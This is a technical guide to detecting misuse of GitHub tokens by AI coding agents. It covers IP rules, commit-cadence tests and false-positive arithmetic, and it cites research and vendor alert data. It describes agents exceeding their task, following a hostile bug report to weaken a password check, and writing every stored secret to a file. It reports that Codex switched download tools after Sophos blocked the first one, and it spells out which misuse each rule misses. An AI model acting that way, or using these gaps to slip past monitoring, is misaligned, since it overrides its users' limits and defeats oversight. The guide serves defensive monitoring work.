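Datadog can spend 24 hours learning a user's common locations before it raises alerts, and it ignores jumps between locations if the user has made them before. It forgets a location that hasn't appeared for 30 days. With this learning, Farah's agent would stop triggering alerts by its second day, but a thief operating from the same data centre region wouldn't trigger them either. Dana's agent is behind a proxy and always appears to be in the proxy's location, so any sudden use of its token from somewhere distant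 would be informative.

Datadog's *GitHub PAT impossible travel event correlated with new user agent observed* fires only when the same token shows both impossible travel and a new user agent within two hours. The second condition should remove many alerts about hosted agents, which tend to use the same version of Git on every machine. However, a provider that updates Git on its machines could cause a burst of alerts across many customers.

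Rules for office hours have a similar weakness, because a rule that accepts the nightly repairs under Dana's name also accepts a thief using her name at 3 a.m. Separate tokens help here too. Dana's own token should be inactive while she sleeps, so the company can still flag its use at unusual hours and check the agent's token against the agent's schedule.

### What an address range can prove

A rule that treats a hosted agent's activity as suspicious whenever it comes from outside the provider's list of outgoing addresses may flag legitimate work. GitHub publishes such a list through its API. It includes the addresses of the machines that run customers' automated jobs, and GitHub's hosted agent works in the same environment. But GitHub says that the list isn't exhaustive, changes it from time to time and recommends against allowing traffic by IP address.

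A bigger problem than the list's size is that any GitHub customer can run a job on a hosted machine and so use an address on the list. A thief with Farah's token could start such a job and clone her company's code from a listed address. A listed address therefore shows only that someone used a GitHub machine, though an unlisted one is still a reason to investigate.

The same applies to any hosted service that sends all its customers' traffic from one set of addresses. Before writing a rule, a company should ask the provider whether it publishes its outgoing addresses and can reserve some for a single customer. A test push is also worthwhile, because GitHub may record the address of an intermediate server at the provider instead of the machine that ran the agent.

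A company can also have GitHub refuse connections from unapproved addresses. GitHub's *Managing allowed IP addresses for your organization* explains that authorised users can connect from any address by default, but an owner can restrict access to private resources with an allow list. The list applies to the whole organisation, so it can't confine Dana's agent to the proxy while letting Emil work from home. If the company adds a hosted provider's shared range for Farah, a thief with anyone's token can connect from that range too.

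### Four rules for IP use

Rules that work better with agents need a separate token for each agent and an agent register, which is a table listing the hash, owner and approved addresses for each agent's token. The published rules lack both, and the rules below assume them. In the rules below, `network` is the ASN that the SIEM looks up from the source address. The thresholds are starting points, and a company should test them on its own past events before sending alerts to analysts.

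```
RULE 1: Registered agent outside its approved networks

Fields:     action, hashed_token, source_ip
Condition:  action is git.push or git.clone
            and hashed_token is in agent_register
            and source_ip is present
            and source_ip is outside that token's approved ranges
Threshold:  1 event
Severity:   high if the approved range belongs to the company
            medium if it is a provider's shared range
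Benign:     a new server or proxy; new provider addresses;
            a developer testing the agent's token on a laptop
```

This is probably the most useful of the four for an agent like Dana's. The proxy has one or a few addresses that rarely change, and the agent has no reason to connect from anywhere else. A single event is enough because any use of the token elsewhere departs from the setup the company chose. For Farah's agent, the approved range includes other customers of the same provider, so the absence of an alert means much less.

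Requiring `source_ip` to be present prevents a flood of alerts if someone turns off IP logging or an update renames the field. A separate check should report missing addresses, since otherwise the rule would stop working without anyone noticing.

Rule 1 would catch a thief who copied Dana's agent token and used it from another country. It wouldn't catch the agent exceeding its task or following hostile instructions, because in both cases the push would come from the proxy as usual. The other three rules have the same limitation, so IP rules mainly defend against stolen credentials.

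```
RULE 2: One token on two unrelated networks

Fields:     timestamp, action, hashed_token, source_ip, network
Condition:  action is git.push or git.clone
            and the same hashed_token appears on different networks
            and the networks are not in related_networks
Threshold:  2 networks within 10 minutes
Severity:   medium
            high if the token is in agent_register
Benign:     switching from office Wi-Fi to a phone;
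            turning a VPN on or off; an agent service that uses
            two cloud companies; one token shared by person and agent
```

Here the rule compares networks and does not check whether anyone could have travelled between them. `related_networks` lists pairs that the company expects to see together, such as its office line and its VPN. Without that list, Emil would trigger an alert almost every time he left the building while working.

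Elastic's rule *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* applies a similar idea to cloud credentials. It flags an Amazon Web Services key used both by GitHub's automated jobs and from an unusual network. This comparison is stronger than one between two arbitrary networks, because a key issued for automated jobs has a known place of use.

The ten-minute window limits what Rule 2 can find. If Dana's agent uses its token for 20 minutes each night, a thief can use it for more than 23 hours a day without overlapping with the agent. A longer window would catch more of this misuse, but it would also flag more people who are changing networks.

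```
RULE 3: A person's token on a cloud network for the first time

Fields:     action, hashed_token, source_ip, network,
            repository_public, user_agent
Condition:  action is git.push or git.clone
            and repository_public is false
            and hashed_token is not in agent_register
            and network belongs to a cloud or hosting company
            and this token has not used that network in 30 days
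Threshold:  1 event
Severity:   low
            medium if the user_agent is also new for this token
Benign:     a developer starts using a hosted agent;
            a cloud-based development machine; a VPN on rented servers
```

Most of these alerts would probably come from developers trying a new tool. They are still useful because the company learns of an agent or cloud machine missing from its register. The usual response would be to check with the developer, issue a separate token for the agent or machine, and add that agent or machine to the register.

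Datadog made the opposite choice in one of its own rules, *GitHub OAuth access token compromise*, which looks for a token used from several networks and with several user agents. Since November 2024, the rule has excluded common public cloud providers. It also filters out known corporate VPNs. These exclusions are a sensible way to reduce noise, and they would stop Farah's agent from triggering unnecessary alerts. But the rule also misses a stolen token used from a rented cloud machine, which is one of the easiest places for a thief to work.

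Low severity keeps Rule 3 from interrupting analysts for every new tool. Similarly, a related Elastic rule, *First Occurrence of IP Address For GitHub Personal Access Token (PAT)* (2023), is a building-block rule, meaning its alerts mainly feed other rules. It uses a 14-day history. Elastic's *GitHub UEBA* (2023) then raises a medium-severity alert when one account has several alerts within an hour.

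```
RULE 4: A new network, then many private clones

Fields:     timestamp, action, hashed_token, source_ip, network,
            repo, repository_public
Condition:  a token appears on a network it has not used in 30 days
            and the same token then clones private repositories
            from that network
Threshold:  more than 5 different repositories within 30 minutes
Severity:   high
Benign:     setting up a laptop in a new place; moving an agent
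            to another host; the first run of a task that covers
            many repositories
```

Rule 4 uses the threshold from Google's rule but starts from a new network instead of a new token, so it can detect the theft of an old token, even one that an agent has used for months. It counts different repositories, so an agent does not trigger the alert by cloning the same one six times. Elastic's *High Number of Cloned GitHub Repos From PAT* also counts different repositories.

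Farah's first large batch of hosted sessions would look like a theft under this rule. If her company plans such work, it can register the new token before the batch starts, so that the analyst can check the alert against the registration. An agent that regularly needs twenty repositories should have its own higher limit, because raising the limit for everyone would also raise it for a thief with Emil's token.

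### What the user agent adds

Some published rules also use the user agent. Datadog's *GitHub personal access token used by previously unseen user agent* learns each token's usual user agents over seven days and fires when a new one appears. According to detection.fyi's list, Elastic has a rule with a 14-day history, on the theory that thieves rarely reproduce their victim's tools.

Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) gives some support to that theory. The researchers followed several campaigns that mapped companies' repositories and members through GitHub's API. They confirmed more than 50 "ghost" accounts, created years earlier and left unused until they began sending requests to many organisations. Some of the programs used the names `GitHub-Company-Scraper` or `GitHub-Scraper-Tool/1.0`, which a simple fixed-pattern rule could find.

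The names were most useful for connecting accounts that otherwise had little in common. In one campaign that used stolen tokens, the name changed from `GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3` to version 1.4 in late December 2025, then to `GitHub-Event-Fetcher/2.2` in January. Dozens of real users' accounts sent requests to a single organisation within a few minutes. An analyst who looked at one account at a time might have mistaken the activity for a developer's new script.

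But whoever writes a program chooses its user agent. Other operators in Datadog's report used names such as `GitHubAnalytics/1.5` and `GitHubDashboard/1.8`, apparently to pass as ordinary reporting tools. A thief who clones with standard Git may not need to invent a name at all. Although an unfamiliar name can justify a closer look, analysts should never close an alert because the name is familiar.

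Agents also make unfamiliar program names more common. If Emil asks his agent for a chart of open pull requests, it may write a small program that calls GitHub's API and name it something like `pr-dashboard/1.0`. Datadog says it has seen more legitimate custom tools, including ones written with AI, whose names resemble those on its list of suspicious programs. A rule that fires on every new name would therefore produce more false positives as developers use agents this way.

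Datadog recommends focusing on successful access to private resources. Most of the scanning it saw involved public data, and the stolen-token campaign that probed private repositories failed. In a rarer case, a program using the name `repo-dumper` cloned data from one organisation's private repository. Datadog had already seen failed attempts from both accounts involved.

The four IP rules would have missed the failed campaign because they examine only pushes and clones. A company also needs GitHub's optional API request events to detect it. Rule 3 might have caught `repo-dumper` if the tokens had not been used from a hosting company's network before. Rule 4 would not have fired, because the clones came from a single repository. A rule that alerts when a new user agent successfully clones a private repository would have worked better in that case, unless the thief had used Git.

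## Commit cadence: what repositories show and how to write a rule

IP rules miss an agent that exceeds its task, because its pushes still come from the usual machine. The timing of those pushes may change, though. Commit cadence is the rate, spacing, bursts and hours of an identity's commits or pushes. A rule can compare this with a behaviour baseline, but the team first has to know how agents commit when nothing is wrong. Researchers have measured that in public repositories and, in one case, inside a company.

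### How much agents commit, and when

Many of the public figures come from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. The version in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) held 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Both are now small samples, since GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

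The number of agent pull requests varies widely between repositories. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. The median repository had only one or two, while the mean works out at nearly 11. A few busy projects therefore account for most of the activity, and a single limit for all repositories would suit hardly any of them.

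High commit volume doesn't indicate agents either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted 13 to 34 merged commits a day in the repositories of four coding-agent tools. VS Code, a conventional project with a large team, had 47.9.

Agents often work in parallel. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, the same agent product had opened both. These figures measure overlap between pull requests, not pushes, and a pull request that stays open for a month overlaps with every other one open in that repository that month. Still, the overlap is consistent with developers running several sessions at once.

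Reviewers cause bursts too. Since August 2025, each comment that tags `@copilot` on one of Copilot's pull requests has started a new session (*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, 2026). A reviewer who leaves four such comments within a few minutes could start four sessions in that time.

There is only weak evidence that commit times distinguish AI-written code from human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits with AI-written code fell outside working hours, only slightly more than among comparable human commits. That difference is too small to help much in a rule for night pushes.

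Studies disagree about commit size. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits made with coding agents add more lines and touch more files than human commits, while those of traditional bots are smaller. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human ones and found a median of 52 added lines for the agent and 28 for humans. But the study that looked at working hours found that AI-involved commits were smaller than human ones. It probably counted a wider range of AI use, including code that a person pasted in or accepted line by line.

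The largest comparison, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports keeping a baseline for each agent. Its dataset contains 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. In the most recent period, the median commit changed 60 lines for Claude Code, 26 for Copilot and 21 for people. A size limit that suits Copilot would therefore flag a typical Claude Code commit.

A cadence rule needs the number of pushes per hour for a single agent. None of these figures gives that, so a company has to measure it in its own log.

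### A baseline that failed within a year

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

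Suppose the company's SIEM had learned its baseline in early 2025, with an alert at double the average, or 42.4 pull requests a month. By April 2026 an average developer would have set it off in an average month. Other baselines would have failed as well:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 | Rule that would misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21.2 | 44.3 | Limit on volume |
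| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines | Limit on size |
| Activity outside office hours | 7% | 11% | Alert on unusual hours |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% | Alert on a missing review |

The change in hours is larger than it looks, because the total rose too. If the percentages also apply to pull requests, the number per developer outside office hours more than tripled.

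Relearning the baseline on the day of the announcement would not have solved the company's problem, because little changed then. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times the pre-AI level after three months and 2 times after nine. Developers started at different times, heavy users' output grew more, and the increase was concentrated in repositories created since 2022, so baselines went out of date at different rates.

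He and colleagues attribute only part of the 2.09-fold rise to AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times. That distinction matters for judging the tools, but a SIEM would have raised alerts on the full rise whatever its cause. The company encouraged AI use and set no limits on AI spending, so the same change would probably take longer elsewhere.

Commit patterns also change over time in accounts without an obvious agent. *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports that median commits per active day in student team projects rose from 3.3 in 2021 to 5.4 in 2025, with no clear change in commit size. Horikawa and colleagues found that, over the years, commits with no sign of AI came to have longer messages and more changed lines per file. Some of those commits may contain unlabelled AI work.

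### Earlier detectors of bots and unusual commits

Researchers were trying to recognise automated accounts well before coding agents became common. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020) identified bots by their repetitive comments, and reported precision and recall of 0.98 on data from 5,000 accounts. Commit messages proved harder to classify. In *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages*, Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2021) reached a precision of 0.80 on 6,922 contributors, even after retraining their model.

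*A Bot Identification Model and Tool Based on GitHub Activity Sequences*, by Chidambaram, Decan and Mens, came closer to measuring cadence. Its model uses the order, variety and timing of an account's recent public activity. The typical bot took about 11 seconds to move from one type of activity to another, while the typical person took seven and a half minutes. On test accounts, the model missed 37 of 414 bots and misclassified 50 of 446 people as bots.

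It needed many activities per account to do that well. With the latest eight activities, it misclassified 25% of accounts, and with 25 activities, 16%. The error rate stayed at or below 10% only with 107 or more activities. An agent that pushes five times a night would take about three weeks to produce that many.

The model also relied heavily on how many different kinds of activity an account performs. The median was four for bots and ten for people. A coding agent that pushes code, opens pull requests and answers comments could easily look more human than the bots in this dataset, which dates from May 2024.

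Recognising an agent's individual commits is harder still. Horikawa and colleagues removed the agents' signatures and trained several detectors on what was left. At the threshold they chose, the best detector had a precision of 0.332, so about two of every three commits it flagged were human. Most of the signal came from long messages and large changes. When they compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, their main detector scored 0.543 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So a company can't substitute writing style for a register of its agents.

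*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) looks for malicious commits directly. Its tool flags a commit that breaks enough of seven rules, which cover things like unusual size, files new to the author and changes to sensitive files. In 15 repositories with 15 known malicious commits between them, it flagged 114 commits, including 8 of the malicious ones, so about one in 14 flagged commits was a known attack. In 100 other repositories with no known attacks, it flagged less than 1% of commits in 56 repositories and less than 5% in 99.

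### What to count, and for whom

A cadence rule should count pushes rather than commits, because commit dates are easy to forge and the number of commits depends on how an agent saves its work. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the commits present when Copilot opens a pull request almost never change a file. A rule that counted commits would include these empty ones.

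The rule should group pushes by token hash, as the IP rules do, rather than by account. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Copilot and Devin act through bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. With those three, grouping by account would mix the developer's pushes with the agent's.

It should also separate types of task. Suppose an agent spends half its hours repairing tests at 2 pushes an hour and the other half updating libraries at 10. Its average of 6 describes neither job. The agent register therefore needs a field for the task, and the simplest arrangement is one token for each recurring job. If a group has too little history for its own baseline, such as a repository with two agent pull requests in three months, the company could pool all agents that do the same type of work.

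The baseline is the mean and variance of pushes per hour over perhaps the last 28 days. It should include only hours when the agent was running. An agent that makes 6 pushes an hour for two hours each night averages 0.5 pushes an hour over the whole day. If the SIEM used that average and treated the pushes as independent, 6 in an hour would look like a 1-in-70,000 event, even though it happens twice every night.

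### The rate test

The rate test asks how likely an hour's count would be if the agent were behaving as usual. Take an agent that averages 6 pushes an hour and makes 18 in one hour. If each push arrives independently of the others, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean:

```
m = 6
P(k pushes)   = e^-m * m^k / k!
P(18 or more) = 1 - [P(0) + P(1) + ... + P(17)]
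              = 0.000057, or about 1 in 17,600
```

But an agent's pushes are rarely independent. A failed test leads to another push, and a developer may start several sessions together. Suppose the variance of the hourly counts is 36 instead of 6. A negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter, `r`, which is smaller when the pushes are more bursty:

```
m = 6, v = 36
r = m^2 / (v - m) = 36 / 30 = 1.2
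P(k pushes)   = Gamma(k + r) / (k! * Gamma(r))
                * (r / (r + m))^r * (m / (r + m))^k
P(18 or more) = 0.0536, or about 1 in 19
```

A company with 200 such agents running all day has 4,800 agent-hours to check. Multiplying by the two probabilities gives very different workloads for the same limit:

| | Independent pushes | Bursty pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance per hour | 6 and 6 | 6 and 36 |
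| Chance of 18 or more in an hour | 1 in 17,600 | 1 in 19 |
| False positives a day at a limit of 18 | 0.3 | 257 |
| Lowest limit with less than one false positive a day | 17 | 50 |

With bursty agents, the team would have to raise the limit to 50 to get below one false positive a day. An agent could then make 49 pushes in an hour, eight times its average, without triggering an alert.

The variance of 36 is an assumption, so before switching the rule on, the team should apply the proposed limit to last month's log and count the hours that exceed it. This check requires no assumption about the distribution. The calculation treats each clock hour separately, but a SIEM that checks the past 60 minutes every five minutes could raise a dozen alerts on one burst unless it groups them.

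Separating tasks can remove some of the burstiness. The agent that alternates between test repairs, at 2 pushes an hour, and library updates, at 10, has an overall variance of 22, even if its pushes within each job are independent. With a separate baseline for each job, the variance falls to that job's mean. Ten pushes in an hour of test repairs would then be rare enough to report, although ten is normal for library updates.

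### The spacing and drift tests

An agent can keep pushing at its usual average rate while the spacing between pushes changes. The spacing test divides the standard deviation of the intervals between pushes by the mean interval. The result is 0 for perfectly regular pushes, about 1 for pushes that occur independently of each other, and above 1 for pushes that come in bursts.

Six pushes at intervals of 12 minutes give a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0. If the five intervals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 minutes, the mean is still 12 but the standard deviation is 22, so the ratio is 1.83. Suppose an agent that reacts to tests and reviewers usually has a ratio near 1.8. One day, its token pushes exactly every ten minutes. Six pushes an hour would pass the rate test, but the spacing test would show that the ratio had dropped to 0 and that something more like a timer was producing the pushes.

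The cause may be harmless, such as a new schedule. Five intervals are also far too few to judge by. Chidambaram and colleagues report error rates for short histories in a different task, but their results suggest waiting for a few dozen intervals. The test should leave out the gaps between sessions, since a 22-hour pause each day would dominate the result.

Slow change needs a running total. The cumulative-sum test adds up each day's excess over the expected number of pushes, after subtracting a small allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

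```
S today = max(0, S yesterday + pushes today - expected - allowance)
alert if S today >= limit
```

Suppose an agent makes 40 pushes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Common settings are an allowance of half a standard deviation, here 5, and a limit of five standard deviations, here 50. If the agent starts making 50 pushes a day, the running total grows by about 5 a day (50 − 40 − 5) and reaches the limit on the tenth day. A rule that only checks whether a day's pushes exceed 70 would probably miss most of those days.

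If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce about one false positive every two and a half years for one agent, or one every five days across 200 agents. Agents that commit in bursts will cause more.

This test works poorly if the SIEM updates the expected number every week, because the expected number then follows the drift and the total stays small. The company therefore needs a recent baseline for rate and spacing. For drift, it needs a second baseline that changes only when someone approves the new level. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a drift test would probably have fired for many developers, and the right response would usually have been to approve a new baseline.

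### Conditions that say more about harm

The agent's push to `deploy-config` was a single event, so it would pass all three tests. Harmless work often fails them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers tended to use Claude Code for refactoring, documentation and tests, and that projects accepted 83.8% of the 567 pull requests studied. A refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, can easily touch 25 repositories and produce 25 pushes in a few minutes. A change in cadence shows that an agent's workload has changed, which seldom justifies waking an analyst.

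Adding a second condition can make a cadence alert meaningful. The most useful is probably a push to a repository outside the agent's task, because it needs no baseline and a single event is enough. This condition works only if the owner has listed the approved repositories in the register. Dana's list would contain only `web-shop`.

Changes to build, workflow or deployment files also deserve attention, because these files determine what runs on a company's machines. Gonzalez and colleagues' tool detected eight malicious commits, all of which changed sensitive files. It missed seven others, six of which also changed sensitive files but triggered too few other rules to be flagged. But ordinary maintenance changes such files too. Of the 34 commits that the tool flagged in Angular.js, a web framework with no known malicious commits, about three-quarters changed a sensitive file. The SIEM has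 to get the list of changed files from a webhook.

A missing review is a poor alert condition by itself because it would mostly flag the normal work of teams that use AI. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that only 24.2% of agent pull requests in popular repositories had received a formal review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) put the review rate among AI developers below 30% for those who run fleets of agents, compared with about 80% for pull requests without traceable AI.

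If a company requires a review before code enters a branch, GitHub records an administrator's override of that requirement as `protected_branch.policy_override`. An agent should almost never cause that event.

The last condition is a push with no open ticket, meaning no task in the company's tracker that would explain it. Gonzalez and colleagues examined the flagged commits in Angular.js and found that half referred to an issue or a merged pull request, which they found very helpful for understanding the author's intent. A nightly job needs a standing ticket, or it will trigger this condition every night. An open ticket doesn't prove that a push is legitimate, because the ticket could itself be a hostile bug report.

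### The combined rule

The rule below uses the agent register from the IP rules, with added columns for task type, approved repositories and ticket. `agent_hours` is the total hours all agents run in a day. The rule uses it to set a burst threshold that would give roughly one false positive a day, before the other conditions reduce that number.

```
RULE 5: Agent cadence with context

INPUT
  pushes      git.push events, duplicates removed
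  files       changed files, from push webhooks
  overrides   protected_branch.policy_override events
  register    token hash, task type, approved repositories, ticket
  sessions    start and end of each agent run

GROUP         hashed_token + task type

BASELINE      last 28 days, hours with a session only
              relearn weekly; leave out hours under investigation
  m, v        mean and variance of pushes per hour
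  c_low, c_high        usual range of the spacing ratio
  ref_mean, ref_sd     pushes per day; change only on approval

EVERY HOUR, for each group
  n         = pushes in the hour
  p         = chance of n or more
              (negative binomial if v > m, otherwise Poisson)
  burst     = p < 1 / agent_hours
  c         = standard deviation / mean of the last 30 intervals
  rhythm    = c < c_low or c > c_high

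EVERY DAY, for each group
  S         = max(0, S + pushes today - ref_mean - ref_sd / 2)
  drift     = S >= 5 * ref_sd

EVERY PUSH
  outside   = repository is not approved for this token
  sensitive = a build, workflow or deployment file changed
  bypass    = an override by the same account in the same
              repository within 10 minutes
  no_ticket = no open ticket for this task

ALERT
  high      if outside and (sensitive or bypass)
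  medium    if outside or bypass
  medium    if (burst or rhythm) and sensitive and no_ticket
  low       if drift: review the reference
  none      otherwise: store the results for later alerts
```

The agent's push to `deploy-config` raises a high-severity alert within minutes because the repository is outside the agent's task and the push changes deployment settings. If Dana had added `deploy-config` to the register the evening before, the rule would not have raised an alert. A planned library update across 25 repositories counts as a burst and changes build files, but it has an open ticket and the owner has approved the repositories, so the SIEM only stores the result.

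The rule still misses a harmful change inside an approved repository. If a hostile bug report leads Dana's agent to weaken a password check in `web-shop`, the agent makes one ordinary push to the right repository, with a ticket to explain it. A person or another program has to read the code to find that change.

Workflow files are easier to protect because an agent that repairs tests rarely needs to edit them. The company could check last month's log for harmless edits, then alert on any edit made with the agent's token. It can also prevent these edits, because GitHub rejects them from a classic token without the `workflow` scope.

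## False positives: the arithmetic, the alert counts and the remedies

Rule 5 stores most bursts without raising an alert, because alerting on every burst would make it hard to find the few that matter. The number of false positives depends as much on how rarely agents do harm as on how good the rule is, but people tend to overlook that rarity when they judge a rule.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for each person who has the disease.

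The same formula gives the precision of a detection rule:

```
precision = (b * r) / (b * r + (1 - b) * f)

b = share of agent-hours that are harmful (the base rate)
r = recall: share of harmful hours that raise an alert
f = false-positive rate: share of harmless hours that raise an alert
```

Take the company with 200 agents running all day, which has 4,800 agent-hours to check. Suppose that one hour in every ten days is harmful, so `b` is 1 in 48,000. The company has a rule that catches 90% of harmful hours and fires on only 0.1% of harmless ones:

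```
false alerts a day = 4,800 * 0.001        = 4.8
true alerts a day  = 0.1 * 0.9            = 0.09
precision          = 0.09 / (0.09 + 4.8)  = 0.018, or about 2%
```

In ten days the analysts open about 49 alerts, of which one is probably real. Improving recall, even to the point of catching every harmful hour, would only raise precision from 1.8% to 2.0%.

To reach a precision of 50%, the rule can raise only one false alert for each true one. That requires `f = b * r / (1 - b)`, which is 0.9 / 47,999, or about 1 in 53,000. The rule above would have to flag harmless hours 53 times less often.

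| False-positive rate per agent-hour | False alerts a day | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.48 | 16% |
| 1 in 53,000 | 0.09 | 50% |

Axelsson's example was a small site that wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day and had two intrusions, each of which touched ten records. He treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a recall of 70%, precision would be about 58%. At 1 in 1,000, the site would have 100 false alarms a day, and precision would drop to about 2% even if the system caught both intrusions.

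The 50% target is a guess about how security staff react to false alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would already have stopped trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

A company therefore has two limits, and it can meet one while failing the other. The first is the alert budget, the number of false positives the team has time to examine each day. At ten minutes each, 4.8 alerts take 48 minutes, which many teams could manage. But few companies run only one rule, and ten rules with the same false positive rate would produce 48 false alerts a day, or eight hours of work. Even when the team has time for every alert, an analyst who has closed 48 harmless ones in a row may not examine the next one carefully.

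Two common ways of describing a rule hide all this. One is accuracy, the share of hours that the rule classifies correctly. A rule that never fires is about 99.998% accurate here, because it misses only the one harmful hour in 48,000. The other is a false-positive rate with no unit. If the SIEM checks each agent every five minutes instead of every hour, it makes 57,600 checks a day, and a 0.1% rate means up to 58 false alerts a day.

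Rule 5 combines conditions because this can remove a much larger share of false alerts than of true ones. Suppose a second condition holds in 1% of the harmless hours that trigger the first rule and in 80% of the harmful ones. Requiring both conditions reduces false alerts to 0.048 a day and true ones to 0.072, for a precision of 60%. That is a large gain in precision for a modest loss of recall, but it assumes that the two conditions rarely occur together in harmless work. A planned refactoring can cause a burst and change build files in the same hour, so a real pair of conditions will usually do worse.

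Nobody knows the true base rate for coding agents. The same rule would have a precision of 16% if harm occurred once a day instead of once in ten days, and 0.2% if it occurred once in a hundred days. Counts of real alerts give some idea of which of these rates is closer to the true one.

### 73,000 alerts from Intezer's customers

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, describes a review of about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. She classes 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as security risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks.

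Fishbein works for Intezer, which counted and labelled the alerts. Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026) promotes the company's "AI SOC", a product that examines alerts automatically (a SOC is a security operations centre, the team that handles alerts). The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding that people need not read most alerts, and Fishbein describes no outside check of the labels. Her main advice, though, is to fix the noisiest old rules, which a company can do without buying anything. The news site The Hacker News republished the text in September under its own byline, so the figures may circulate without Intezer's name.

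None of the real attacks came from a company's own agent. The ones she describes are mostly phishing emails that use the names of AI companies as bait. The review therefore contains no confirmed case of what a rule for agents is meant to catch. This is consistent with a very low base rate, but the existing rules could also have missed such cases, which a count of alerts would leave out.

The 5.8% matters more for precision. Fishbein's examples include an agent that wrote every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file because it needed one token, and a code editor that opened a tunnel from a laptop to the public internet. Neither involved an attacker, and both resemble the second explanation for Dana's push, in which the agent exceeds its task. Someone should respond to such an alert, so it isn't a false positive. If these alerts count as true positives, the precision of the AI-related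 alerts is almost 6%, or about one in 17, compared with about one in 5,000 if only attacks count.

Fishbein also reports how Intezer's system had handled the same alerts in production. It gave 79.8% a benign verdict, closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. At least 14% of the alerts were noise according to the later review but had not received a benign verdict. Since the system closed more alerts than it called benign, it must also have closed at least 1,400 that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Closing them may have been right, but it shows why a company should check which alerts an automated system closes as well as which it escalates.

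A few rules caused many of the false positives. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It fired on `Expand.exe`, a Windows program for unpacking files, which a developer's coding agent was using to set up its shell. For the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign, depending on the rule. Even the signed installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected".

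AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Some of that growth may come from Intezer's expansion, because Fishbein mentions new customers joining during the period. Still, a team that bases its alert budget on last spring's volume will probably find it too small.

### A week of Sophos data

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows computers running the company's security software. Its analysts counted the machines on which rules blocked something an AI agent had started. By this count, credential access made up 56.2% of the blocks, and execution, meaning ways of running code that attackers favour, made up another 28.8%.

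The credential rule with the most alerts fires when a program decrypts the passwords and cookies that a browser has stored. One cause was GStack, a set of add-on skills for coding agents, which decrypts browser data so an agent can operate the browser. Sophos considers the example it shows to be almost certainly harmless, but says the rule should have fired.

In another example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site using `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. After several more attempts over ten minutes, Codex switched to a second tool, `bitsadmin`, and Sophos blocked that too. Security teams used to treat this kind of switch as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have stopped.

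Sophos also has silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. The order changes under these rules, with evasion at 38.5% and command and control (contact with an outside server that could give instructions) at 34.0%. What agents appear to set off most therefore depends heavily on which rules are counted.

The figures are shares of an unstated total, and nobody can work out a false-positive rate from them without the number of machines or of harmless agent runs. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump". The figures also aren't directly comparable with Intezer's, because a laptop that sets off one rule 500 times adds 500 to a count of alerts but only one to a count of machines.

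Both datasets come mainly from endpoints, the laptops and other computers where agents run programs. Neither measures commits or pushes, so they don't show that 94% of a company's code-host alerts would be noise. The general pattern probably still applies, with rules written to catch attackers firing on ordinary agent work and a handful of rules causing most of the alerts.

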